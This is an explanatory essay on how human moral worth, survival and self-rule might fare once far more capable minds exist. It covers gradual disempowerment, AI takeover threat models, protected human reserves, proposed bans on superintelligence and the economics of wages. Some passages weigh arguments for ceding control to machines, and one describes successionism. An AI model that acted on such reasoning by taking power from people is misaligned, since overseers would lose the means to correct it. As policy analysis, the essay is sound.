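# Human life among far more capable minds: its value, self-rule and protected human spaces

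## What does the question ask, and what does it assume?

Humans are the most capable thinkers on Earth, which lets them decide how other animals live, what happens to the land and, as far as their conflicts with one another allow, how they themselves live. Until recently, few people had a practical reason to wonder how humans would fare as the second most capable kind of mind, and the subject belonged mostly to theology and fiction. Philosophers and AI researchers now discuss it too. They disagree about whether ordinary human lives would still matter in such a world, whether people would still run their own affairs, and whether setting aside a place for humans, perhaps the Earth or the whole solar system, would let them carry on.

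### The minds in question

The phrase *far more capable minds* covers artificial, digital or enhanced minds that greatly outperform humans at nearly every task, including science, engineering, strategy and persuasion. Many authors use *superintelligence* for roughly the same thing. The phrase excludes a machine that beats everyone only at chess or proving theorems, and one that works about as well as a good professional in every field.

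A *digital mind* is a mind that runs on computing hardware, whether copied from a human brain or built from scratch. A digital mind could also be far more capable than a human, but neither trait implies the other. A faithful digital copy of an average librarian would have average ability, while a person with a heavily re-engineered brain might be far more capable and still be made of living tissue.

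The effect of a wide margin on ordinary life is hard to picture. To help, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) imagines the discoveries and inventions of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years, with about 200 days between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb. Human thinking does not speed up to match, so a second version of the thought experiment keeps the century at its normal length but has everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. This version isolates the effect of speed, which would strain parliaments and courts even if every machine involved meant well.

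The question assumes that far more capable minds come to exist and that they persist. If they disappeared after ten years, humans might be left roughly where they are now. It also assumes that some humans are still alive when the new minds have the upper hand. It assumes very little else. There might be one such mind or billions of them, and they might be kind, hostile or indifferent. They might also feel nothing, since a system could in principle outdo every living engineer without having any experiences. Whether the new minds have lives that matter is therefore a separate issue from how capable they are, and much of the argument about replacing humanity depends on the answer.

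Forecasts of when such minds will arrive differ by decades. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026, the median expert gave 2050 for a somewhat lower bar, assuming AI clears it this century. Part of the current dispute is about which evidence to trust. Mother Jones, in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), contrasts the evaluation group METR's finding that progress at the AI company Anthropic is running at very roughly twice its earlier pace with richer data from its rival OpenAI that show only a small speed-up. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that records of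 real work inside OpenAI and Google fall well short of the fast forecasts.

The question is what becomes of human life if such minds arrive and stay, so nobody has to settle that dispute to take it up. A reader who expects them in two years and a reader who expects them in two hundred can argue about it on equal terms, though it will feel more urgent to the first. Neither forecast quite describes the minds at issue here, since an AI that slightly outperforms the best human experts is not yet far more capable than they are.

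### Survival, self-rule and moral worth

Discussions of the danger from AI often treat several outcomes as one. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports the results of a December 2024 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. One question asked for the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the median answer was 10 percent. One researcher who gave that answer might have been thinking only of everyone's death, and another only of a long and comfortable life under machine rule. These are very different predictions about what would become of humans.

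A commenter on the forum post *Sanctuary for Humans* separated humanity's survival from its control of the future, and thought losing control was much more likely than everyone dying. This distinction improves on the survey question, but it leaves out whether human lives would keep their moral worth, which neither survival nor control can guarantee.

Survival means that living biological humans continue to exist, regardless of how well they live, how many there are, or who is in charge.

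Self-rule here means *human sovereignty*, the ability of humans, collectively, to settle their own affairs without a stronger party's permission. A population can have a great deal of freedom and still lack sovereignty if a stronger party can veto its decisions. *Disempowerment* is the loss of sovereignty while humans remain alive, possibly in comfort. This can happen without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the main systems of society in small steps, through existing trends and incentives, without a sudden leap in technology or a hostile machine. The paper still counts this as an existential catastrophe.

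A handful of people who control the most capable machines might use them to rule everybody else, a case that does not fit these definitions well. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat this risk, human takeover, as separate from the risk of AI takeover. Most people would lose their say in either case, but under a human takeover they would lose it to other humans, and some of the remedies would be old political ones.

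Moral worth is the hardest of the three to define. A being has *moral status* if its interests count morally for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* gives the example that an animal has moral status if there is some moral reason to avoid its suffering for the animal's own sake, whatever the consequences for anyone else. Asking whether human lives would keep their worth means asking whether humans would keep their moral status and whether their interests would count as much as they do now.

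Having worth in this sense differs from having it recognized. The same entry notes that people have routinely denied the moral status of foreigners, racial minorities, women and the disabled. On almost any view today, the victims had that status all along. Far more capable minds could make the same mistake about humans. That would be a disaster for humans, but would not show that human lives had lost their worth.

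Survival, self-rule and moral worth can each fail while the other two hold.

A human republic could make its own laws among far more intelligent neighbours who respected it, and still be destroyed if a nearby star exploded and killed every citizen before anyone could help. The republic would not have survived, but its self-rule would have ended only in the trivial sense that nobody was left to exercise it. No one would have taken it away, and each death would be as grave as a death is now.

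People could lose self-rule alone if everyone were healthy, housed and safe, but an administrator far cleverer than any human cancelled any law it thought unwise. The way we ordinarily treat children shows why people's worth could survive this. On the usual view, a seven-year-old has the highest moral status, yet adults may overrule her in some matters for her own good. Adults in that world would be in a similar position, except that a child grows out of it.

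The failure of worth is harder to imagine and more contentious. Suppose that humans keep the Earth and their parliaments because the stronger minds signed a treaty and always keep treaties. Suppose also that a life's moral weight depends on how rich and complex the mind is, and that the new minds are so rich that a human death matters about as much compared with one of theirs as a mouse's death does compared with a human's. These people would be alive and sovereign, but their lives would have lost much of their relative weight. Many philosophers would reject the second supposition, but it only has to be coherent for the case to show that securing humans' territory and self-rule doesn't settle how much their lives matter.

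### Value to others and value for its own sake

A human life can be valuable in two ways. One is *instrumental value*, which the EA Forum's *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value* defines as the value a thing has through its effects on other things. A worker has it for an employer, a friend for a friend, and a beetle for a naturalist who wants to know how it lives. Far more capable minds might value humans for their labour, for their company or out of curiosity, but these reasons would probably not last equally long. Minds that do nearly every task better would have little use for human labour. Human company might keep its appeal for longer, at least among minds that came from human ones. Curiosity could last a long time or run out once there was nothing left to learn, and satisfying it may not require more than a few humans.

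*Final value* is the value a thing has as an end, for its own sake. Writers often call this intrinsic value, but *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) distinguishes the two. In the usage that goes back to the philosopher G. E. Moore, a thing has intrinsic value to the extent that its value depends on its internal properties. A wedding ring suggests that final and intrinsic value may differ, though they look the same from a traditional point of view. Its owner may treasure it for its own sake, and not for any use she makes of it, yet an exact duplicate would not do, because what she treasures depends partly on the ring's history.

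If the value of a human life depends entirely on what is inside that life, the arrival of more capable minds cannot reduce it, because their arrival changes nothing inside a human being. If part of the value depends on how humans relate to everything around them, such as being the only creatures who understand the universe, these minds could take that part away. They could conceivably add to it as well, if humans became rare or came to matter as the ancestors of everyone else.

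A similar distinction applies to reasons for treating a being well. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, Immanuel Kant thought that people should avoid cruelty to animals because the habit might spread to how they treat one another. This reason protects animals, but not for their own sake. Powerful minds might likewise spare humans to keep up their own habits of restraint, or because other powerful minds were watching. Humans would have reason to be grateful, but also to worry about what would happen if the habits or the observers changed. Reasons based on moral status are supposed to be more dependable. They apply to every moral agent, including non-human ones such as the intelligent Martian in the encyclopedia's example. They would therefore also apply to a far more capable mind if it is a moral agent, though it might not act on them.

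A being can keep all its value and still lose out when its interests are weighed against those of others. Philosophers disagree about what moral status requires in such cases. On the utilitarian account, it requires that a being's interests be included in the sum that determines the best action. Human interests would always be included, but larger interests on the other side could always outweigh them. On non-utilitarian accounts, moral status provides reasons that come before the sum and can conflict with it. A being with full moral status, the highest degree, is so strongly protected against being killed that in most circumstances it would be wrong to kill it even to save several others. If a trillion flourishing digital minds could use the land occupied by one human village, the two kinds of account may support opposite decisions.

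A larger benefit is also different from a higher moral status, though the two are easily confused. If a rescuer can save either a person or a rabbit from death, and death would take far more from the person, the rescuer has a much stronger reason to save the person, even if the two have the same moral status. Similarly, if a digital mind above the human level would lose ten thousand years of rich experience and a human would lose forty, that may be a reason to save the digital mind first. It does not follow that the human has a lower moral status, or that anyone may kill the human to benefit the digital mind.

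### Two broad answers

One answer to the question is that humans need a *protected human space*, a region that belongs to them alone and in which far more capable minds do not act, except perhaps to guard it. *Sanctuary for Humans* would reserve the Earth or the solar system. Supporters often compare the size of such a reserve with the *cosmic endowment*, the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach. A single planet is a tiny fraction of that. But a protected space has to include some sunlight as well as land, because minds that use a lot of energy might want to build a *Dyson swarm*, a cloud of collectors around a star that captures much or all of its light. A complete swarm inside the Earth's orbit would leave the planet dark.

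A protected human space would also need a *guardian*, the power that enforces its limits. The guardian would probably have to be far more capable than humans to keep out other minds that are. But then it could presumably overrule the people inside whenever it chose. So the space might secure human survival but leave human sovereignty in doubt.

The opposing answer is that no such space would last or be justified, and people reach it for very different reasons. *Successionism* is the view that it would be acceptable or good for other minds to replace humanity. A successionist can object that a reserve keeps resources from minds that would make better use of them. Other critics care about human survival as much as the reserve's supporters do, but doubt that its boundary would hold. A promise to respect it would have to bind minds that humans cannot overpower or outwit, and whatever those minds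 turn into, for longer than any human institution has lasted. Some of these critics conclude that nobody should build far more capable minds.

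## Could human self-rule be a passing phase of history?

The argument that human self-rule could be a passing phase starts with the fact that humans have run the Earth for only a small part of its history. They came to run it because they were more capable than anything else alive, and that lead may end. If a group that rules through greater capability stops ruling once something else is more capable, human self-rule may end too. Most of the dispute is about whether humans would lose control if they lost that lead. Someone can accept the rest of the argument and still expect humans to stay in charge.

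### How long humans have ruled, and why

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and *Homo sapiens* about 300,000. For most of those 300,000 years, other kinds of human also existed. According to Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, humanity last shared the planet with other talking, tool-making minds 40,000 years ago, in ice-age Europe. If the Earth's history took one day, humans would have been the only such minds for about the last three quarters of a second.

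Even that is a generous measure of human rule. The people of 40,000 years ago lived in scattered bands and ran their own affairs mostly because nobody stronger was there to interfere. Humans began farming about 12,000 years ago and have been able to alter the whole planet's climate for perhaps two centuries. Most people since the first cities have also lived under kings, landlords or empires, so for them self-rule has meant only that their rulers were human.

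The short history of human rule is not in itself a sign that it will end soon. Dinosaurs would have looked like newcomers after their first million years, and they lasted for well over a hundred million more. The time spans matter because they show that human rule had a beginning, and presumably a cause that could stop operating.

Capability is the usual candidate for that cause. Elephants and bears are far stronger than people, but people have language, tools and large-scale cooperation, and they pass on what they learn. Neanderthals had some of this too. Aguirre attributes their extinction wholly or partly to *Homo sapiens*, while archaeologists still debate the roles of climate, small numbers and interbreeding. Nobody has shown that a typical Neanderthal was less intelligent than a typical modern human. If capability explains the outcome, it must be the capability of whole populations,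 including their size and how well they organise. Machines could then overtake humanity by being numerous, fast and well coordinated, even if no single machine were a genius.

### How rule could slip away without a fight

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how humans could lose control to machines that never try to take it. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people can vote and choose what to buy. *Position*, the version of the paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes these explicit controls from the implicit influence people have because the systems can't work without human participation. This dependence keeps the systems roughly in line with what humans want.

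Firms need workers and customers, and most customers get their money from work. Suppose machines do the work better for less. A firm that replaces its staff undercuts one that doesn't, so even owners who would like to keep people on come under pressure to let them go. Wages fall, and so does households' share of spending. Production then shifts toward what other firms, governments and machines buy.

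A state needs taxes, soldiers, officials and enough consent to avoid a revolt. These needs have given ordinary people leverage, because a government that ruined or enraged its population lost revenue and recruits. A government that is funded by taxes from AI companies and relies on machines for administration, policing and defence has much less to lose by ignoring its citizens. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, told Wiblin in an interview that liberal democracy was a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily.

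Oil states offer a partial test of whether self-rule depends on governments needing their citizens. Political scientists have long argued that governments with oil money answer less to their citizens, and several Gulf monarchies fit the pattern. But Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so democratic institutions may outlast the need that helped to produce them. Norway still needs nurses, soldiers and engineers, though, so its example doesn't show what would happen in a state that needed nobody.

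Culture has depended on people in a similar way. A set of beliefs that led its followers to starve or to stop having children tended to die out with them, which kept cultures within limits that people could survive. Machines that write, advise and keep people company loosen those limits, because ideas can then spread even if the people who hold them become unable to work or die.

These changes reinforce one another. Voters might ask the state to protect jobs, but the companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, win looser rules, and profit more. None of this requires an AI system to disobey anyone, so Kulveit and colleagues think that getting each system to do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent the outcome.

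The early stages might be hard to recognise. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, humans will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. A translator who loses her clients to a colleague with better software, for example, would think she had lost them to another person.

Delegation alone is not disempowerment either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says people are permanently disempowered when they have lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. A parliament that lets machines draft every bill still rules if it could take the work back, though it is hard to know whether it could without trying. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that the concept still needs a formal framework,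 and that the decline may be too subtle to notice before human authority has gone. Duvenaud gives a 70 to 80 percent chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, but this can only be an informed guess because there is no agreed way to measure the process.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that hardly anyone in these scenarios fights back. Every feedback loop in them makes matters worse, whereas real societies argue about new technologies, organise against them and sometimes reverse course. This is a fair reason to be less confident in the forecast, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Conflict can also weaken human self-rule, as when fear of a rival leads a government to automate its army.

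### Weak parties who kept their standing

If capability settled everything, weak parties would never keep anything for long, and some plainly do.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson expects human owners of capital to end up somewhat like a retired surgeon whose hands are too shaky to operate, but who may live better than surgeons who still work. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs earn wages, the ease of making more AIs could push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever remained at more than 50 percent. People wouldn't need to be good investors, because machines could invest for them.

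The surgeon's comfort depends on courts, banks and police. *Also very rough response*, a reply by a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that property rights hold only while a state enforces them, so more would depend on the state than does now. Davidson answered that everything already depends on it. Someone replying on the co-author's behalf pointed out that a worker who loses her savings can go on earning, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This answers Davidson well. The courts that protect the surgeon also belong to a society in which nearly everyone expects to grow old, and far more capable minds might have no such stake in the rules.

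Small differences in returns could also matter. Suppose humans start with 90 percent of all wealth and machines with 10 percent, everyone reinvests everything, and human wealth grows by 5 percent a year while machine wealth grows by 7 percent. After 200 years, humans hold about 17 percent. If machines invested as well for humans as for themselves, the gap in returns would disappear, but the human share could still shrink if humans spent more of their income than machines did.

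Many people own almost nothing, so Davidson thinks the likelier danger is that a few humans end up with nearly all the power. Human rule would then continue, but in a narrow and ugly form. He guesses that a future in which AI does what people intend but every human still loses power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI that doesn't do what people intend.

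He also finds it hard to see how presidents and the heads of AI companies could lose their own power while their machines served them faithfully. The British monarchy suggests one way. *Also very rough response* gives the example of the tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. It descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century, when the monarch had a real say in the duties and could spend the proceeds. The monarch has since lost that power, though the office still carries the royal name. No monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708, either. If a government's machines serve the state as an institution, officials may end up approving decisions they barely understand, but if the machines serve one president, that president becomes something close to a dictator.

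Another participant in the exchange thought that kings were a poor example of gradual loss. Charles I defied Parliament and was beheaded, James II tried again and was deposed, and the French beheaded Louis XVI. Later British kings gave way politely with those examples in mind. This is a reasonable correction about how kings lost power, but it doesn't make the comparison more comforting. The monarchs who did best kept their lives, palaces and income but gave up governing. They now keep their position because the public is fond of them and they are useful at ceremonies, and Parliament could end the arrangement with a statute. Far more capable minds might keep humans in comfort for similar reasons, but humans would still have lost their sovereignty.

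Microstates seem more hopeful because they govern themselves. Liechtenstein has about 40,000 people and has had no army since 1868. Its neighbours could occupy it quickly, but they would gain little and would weaken rules about borders that they also rely on. Stronger countries might also object, as they did by force after Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990. But today's microstates are the ones that survived, so they make small states look safer than they have been. The Holy Roman Empire contained some 300 states in the late eighteenth century, and only about 40 German states remained by 1815. Most Indigenous peoples who met expanding industrial states fared even worse.

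Liechtenstein is safe largely because no strong state can ignore all the other strong states. Humans could be protected in the same way among many far more capable minds if those minds kept one another in check and the rules that shielded weaker machines from stronger ones also covered humans. This protection would fail if one mind dominated or if the strong ones struck a deal among themselves. But the people of Liechtenstein are as clever as the Swiss, so they can spot a bad clause in a treaty. Humans might be unable to do so if far more capable minds drafted the treaty.

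Losing capability does not automatically mean losing rule, but the cases give little support to the arrangement that humans would need. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thezvi describes this arrangement: AI outdoes humans by a widening margin in essentially every domain while humans keep effective control of the future. The closest everyday parallel may be a baby who gets much of what it wants because its parents arrange their days around it, but who governs nothing.

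### Deciding not to build them

Far more capable minds will not arrive unless somebody builds them, or builds the machines that do. Aguirre calls their supposed inevitability "a choice masquerading as fate". Jedlička takes a similar idea from Roland's *War and Technology*, that a new technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. On this view, the argument from history describes what will happen unless people intervene, which they can do.

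Aguirre wants them to do so early because he thinks control would be impossible later. He compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required everyone to do what the fern wants, it would make no difference. He supports this with Ashby's law of requisite variety, under which a control system needs roughly as many settings as the thing it controls has ways to vary. The law supports his claim less than he suggests, since a controller only needs to govern the outcomes it cares about. A taxi passenger can direct the car by giving an address, without understanding the engine. But she does need a driver who wants to take her there, and Aguirre's deeper worry is that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence that wants to do what people ask.

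He proposes prohibiting superintelligence, and preventing machines that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence unless their makers can show that they are safe and controllable. Narrower or less autonomous AI tools could continue. He would set hard caps of 10²⁷ basic arithmetical operations on the computation behind any AI output, including training, and 10²⁰ operations a second on running speed. The first cap is higher than the total used by any system trained by early 2025. Developers of machines with all three traits would be liable for harm without anyone having to prove fault, and the most capable systems would need a licence before development began.

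Enforcement would rely on the hardware. Only one company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the relevant chips, and another, TSMC, makes the vast majority of the chips themselves. The chips could carry locks like those in mobile phones. These locks would reveal a chip's location, restrict which other chips it could connect to, or stop it from running without fresh permission.

The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre co-founded, takes a similar position in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which came out of a meeting in New Orleans that January. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Humans would decide whether and how to delegate decisions to AI, and would need both the authority and the capacity to understand and override it. Requiring capacity addresses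 the problem of the monarch who signs everything. The signatories also oppose legal personhood for AI and designing AI that would deserve it.

Such a ban has to hold everywhere. Aguirre accepts that a developer can usually escape a local ban by moving, so he proposes that China and the United States each decide against superintelligence for their own reasons, then agree with other countries on verification. He notes that armies have not built cloned or genetically engineered supersoldiers, though they probably could. But they held back by choice, and he admits that the record of stopping major powers from developing a technology they strongly want "isn't great".

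A ban may also have to hold for a very long time, and enforcing it would get harder. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed to recognise images at a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for the most capable systems, one that needs 10²⁷ operations today would need about 10²³ in ten years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and would eventually be policing ordinary computers. Even a ban with only a 1 percent chance of failing each year would have about a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and almost none of lasting a thousand years. For a 90 percent chance of lasting a thousand years, the yearly risk would have to be about one in 9,500.

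The calculation assumes a constant risk, but that risk might fall over time if the ban became an entrenched norm. Supporters can also reply that they aren't asking for a permanent ban. The signatories' prohibition lapses when its conditions are met, and Aguirre leaves open going further later, with strong safety guarantees and after a worldwide discussion. But the ban can't end unless someone solves the safety problem.

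Waiting also has drawbacks. Aguirre grants that cures would come more slowly, which matters most to people who are ill now. Others worry that humanity would destroy itself by some other means in the meantime. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* replies that nearly all the other dangers also come from human activity, so a humanity organised enough to maintain the pause could probably manage them. This argument is weaker if the pause only just holds, or if a few governments maintain it by force.

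Davidson rejects the aim of keeping humans in control. He thinks it could be a grave mistake to refuse machines control if there were strong evidence that they were wiser than people and cared about people. He compares human decision-makers in that world to a ten-year-old with big decisions to make. Aguirre allows that humanity might one day choose to let machines run the world. Self-rule would then end by consent, which is better than losing it gradually without choosing to, but later generations would not have consented and might be unable to regain it.

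### Keeping pace by enhancement

Humans might also try to keep up by changing their genes, using implants or eventually moving to computing hardware. They could do this slowly enough to decide at each stage whether they liked the result. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a scenario in which humanity grows at its own pace and perhaps begins its own intelligence explosion in as little as a thousand years.

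Slow enhancement looks like a poor way to win a race against AI. A child with improved genes takes about twenty years to grow up, while an AI can think faster than a brain, copy itself easily, and combine what the copies learn in a single mind. Enhancement would therefore preserve human self-rule only if a ban held the machines back in the meantime. Humans would also need a large enough share of the cosmic endowment to grow to the level of the strongest minds, and they would not have it if machines had already claimed nearly everything.

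Supporters of a ban may not welcome the idea. In the declaration's preamble, the Future of Life Institute condemns an "influential fringe" that advocates "altering or replacing humanity itself". Few people would apply that criticism to a hearing implant, but it is hard to reconcile with the changes humans would need to match a superintelligence.

Whether self-rule survives also depends on who counts as human. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* counts all minds that grow out of present human civilisation as humanity's future, even if few or none of them are biological humans. By that standard, self-rule would survive if those minds governed. But people who declined enhancement would still live among far more capable minds, perhaps including their own great-grandchildren, and would have no more power to overrule them than to overrule equally capable machines.

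## Why has human life been cheap, and could that change?

For most of history, human life was cheap in two senses. It was cheap to lose, in that people died easily and nobody spent much to save them, and cheap to keep, in that one more person needed only a little food, land and fuel. This cheapness, like human self-rule, may be limited to one period of history. Far more capable minds could change it in ways that make some people very rich and leave others unable to afford food.

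### Cheap to lose

Before modern medicine, about half of all children died before they grew up. In Sweden, which founded the first national office for population statistics in 1749, records show that 40 percent of children died before the age of 15 between 1750 and 1780. Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019) gives an average of 49 percent for 17 hunter-gatherer societies, and no society it covers, from ancient Rome to imperial China, did much better for long. Gaps in the records probably make these estimates too low, because officials often left infants out and small bones decay quickly. Birth rates also support the estimates. Couples typically had many more than four children, yet the population hardly grew, so a large share of those children must have died before having any of their own.

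Lives were easily lost mainly because nobody knew how to save them. Parents tried to save their children, but even money rarely helped. Queen Anne, who could call on any doctor in Britain, had at least seventeen pregnancies and outlived all her children. For almost two thousand years, European surgeons' most common procedure was bloodletting, which hurt patients and did them no good.

Lack of means no longer explains most child deaths. The share of children who die before 15 has fallen from one in four in 1950 to about 4 percent, and in several countries it is about 0.3 percent. In Niger it is still 15 percent. WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) estimates that 4.9 million children under five died in 2024, and that proven, low-cost measures and good health care could have prevented most of these deaths. These lives are cheap in a harsher sense than Swedish lives were in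 1750, because other people could have saved them but spent the money on something else. The decline in child deaths has slowed by more than 60 percent since 2015, so better technology alone does not ensure that every life is valued.

### What people pay for safety

Economists measure what people will pay for safety with the *value of a statistical life*. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, and each would pay $1,420 to remove it. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death, so the value of a statistical life in this group is $14.2 million. This is also the current official figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). The department adjusts its figure for prices and incomes, and the figure for 2012 was $9.1 million. The department's *Revised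 Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) notes that people already weigh safety against money when they choose jobs and buy products.

The $14.2 million figure describes small risks spread over many people, and hardly anyone would accept that sum in exchange for certain death. The figure also depends heavily on what people can afford. Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, compared surveys from many countries and found that a 10 percent rise in income raises the figure by about 5.5 percent in richer countries and about 10 percent in poorer ones. If the figure is proportional to income, a country with half the income of another has half the value of a statistical life, but this doesn't mean that its people matter half as much or love their children less.

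Great wealth would greatly raise the value of a statistical life. A woman who earns $70,000 a year and has forty years to live would earn $7 million a year if her income rose a hundredfold. At the elasticity for richer countries, 0.55, the value of a statistical life would rise by a factor of 100^0.55, or about 12.6, to $179 million. If it rose in step with income, it would reach $1.42 billion. The lower figure is hard to believe, because she would expect to earn $280 million over those forty years, and most people would give up at least their future earnings to stay alive. Estimates based on today's incomes probably don't apply to incomes that high.

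Now suppose medicine also gives her a thousand years instead of forty. If every year counts equally, the higher figure rises another 25-fold, to $35.5 billion. If she cares 2 percent less about each year than about the one before, it rises only 1.8-fold, to about $2.6 billion. A few hours in a car carry roughly a one-in-a-million chance of death. She would pay between $2,600 and $35,500 to avoid that risk, compared with about $14 today, so people in her position might refuse to go near a road.

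All of this is money people would spend on their own safety. A woman with no income could pay nothing, even if she had the same thousand years ahead of her. Whether far more capable minds raised the value of human life in this sense would therefore depend on how much of the new wealth reached each person.

### Cheap to keep

DeLong's *Must-Read* (2015) reprints a remark, attributed to a 1965 NASA report, that man is the "lowest-cost, 150-pound, nonlinear, all-purpose computer system" that unskilled labour can mass-produce. The remark was a joke, but a person does run on little power. A diet of 2,000 kilocalories a day supplies about 97 watts, as much as an old-fashioned light bulb uses, and the brain uses about 20 watts of that.

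A modern life takes far more energy than the body alone. Nana Bianca's *The Top Countries by Energy Consumption Per Capita in 2024* gives 73 gigajoules a year for the average person in the world and 217 for the average North American. That is about 2,300 and 6,900 watts of continuous use, or 23 and 69 times the body's own 100 watts. Our World in Data reports that the average person in the countries that use the most energy uses up to 100 times as much as people in some of the poorest. Food also takes land, because crops turn only around 1 percent of the sunlight that falls on them into food energy, and often less, so feeding even one person requires a field.

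Estimates for a digital mind are much less reliable, since nobody has built one that is known to match a person. A commenter on *What about the horses*, a forum post about AI and wages, compares a human who needs "(say) 100 watts" with an AI that needs 10, but the 10 watts is hypothetical. *Sanctuary for Humans* suggests that people might live digitally on a thousandth or a millionth of what a biological life takes, but gives no calculation.

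Guesses about how much computing a brain does differ by factors of thousands. If 10¹⁵ operations a second were enough to match one, a single high-end AI chip from 2022, which draws about 700 watts, could roughly keep up. If it took 10¹⁷, the digital mind would need a hundred such chips and 70,000 watts, about ten times what a North American uses for everything. By this rough comparison, the brain needs less power than the chips in either case.

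It may not stay cheaper for long. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that pace a thousandfold gap would close in under three years, though this trend is in prices, not energy use, and physical limits must eventually stop it. Epoch AI also estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million copies of a leading model at once. Few people would count these software agents as minds equal to a human's, but if that estimate is right, the number of artificial workers could grow very quickly. Another commenter on *What about the horses* points out that a new human worker takes about twenty years and some $300,000 to produce, while a new AI worker takes about twenty minutes.

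Keeping digital minds comfortable might also take less energy than keeping physical people comfortable. A commenter on *Sanctuary for Humans* notes that a virtual beach only has to look right to the person standing on it, so it might need no more computing than the person does. Regular trips to Mars for physical people could take millions of times the energy needed to keep them alive. Energy figures can't settle whether minds that need less energy should take priority over those that need more, because that is a moral question.

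### When land costs more than work earns

Humans could become very rich and still be unable to live on their wages. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains how with a standard formula in which output depends on technology, labour, capital and land. Investment can add machines and artificial workers, but not land. As artificial workers multiply, each worker has less land to work with and adds less to output, so wages fall unless technology improves fast enough to compensate.

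A small example shows the size of the effect. Let output equal *A* × *L*^0.6 × *K*^0.2 × *W*^0.2, where *A* is technology, *L* is labour, *K* is capital and *W* is land. In a competitive market, workers receive 60 percent of output, and owners of capital and landowners receive 20 percent each. Suppose each human worker earns $40,000 a year at the start, and the land needed to feed one person rents for $200.

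In one scenario, artificial workers arrive who can do everything a human can. The supply of labour and the stock of capital both grow a thousandfold, better technology doubles what the same inputs produce, and the amount of land stays the same. Output rises by a factor of 2 × 1,000^0.8, or about 500. Workers still receive 60 percent of output, but there are a thousand times as many of them, so each earns about half as much as before. Landowners still receive a fifth of output from the same acres, so rents rise about 500-fold.

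| Yearly amount per person | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human wage | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Rent of the land that feeds one person | $200 | $100,000 |
| Income from an average share of all property | $27,000 | $33 million |
| Income from 1 percent of an average share | $270 | $330,000 |

A person with only her $20,000 wage can pay just a fifth of the rent on the land that feeds her, although the wage would still buy plenty of manufactured goods. Someone who owns just 1 percent of an average share of the world's property can pay the rent and have $230,000 left. The table assumes that humans own all the property, including the artificial workers. Even if better farming halved the land each person needed, the rent would still be $50,000. Indoor farms need less land but more electricity, which the artificial workers also need.

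Epoch AI gives about a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Technology might keep wages up for a long time, but it can't improve forever. Growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The Sun gives out vastly more energy than the Earth receives, which could delay the fall in wages but wouldn't prevent it if the number of artificial workers kept growing.

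Other economists expect a smaller fall in wages, or a later one. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by Anthropic, has an extreme scenario in which wages for cognitive work in 2030 are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, which would be painful but far from starvation. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that labour's share of income will probably approach zero, but doesn't predict whether wages themselves will rise or fall. Both are compatible with an eventual collapse in wages, as is a long period of rising pay. In his talk *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek says wages will probably rise until automation passes some threshold and then drop suddenly, so good wages in 2030 would be weak evidence about wages in 2060.

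### The horse and the engine

Something similar happened to horses when railways arrived. People predicted the end of horse transport, and the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 to one in three years. But trains brought goods and passengers to stations, and horses had to carry them the rest of the way. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

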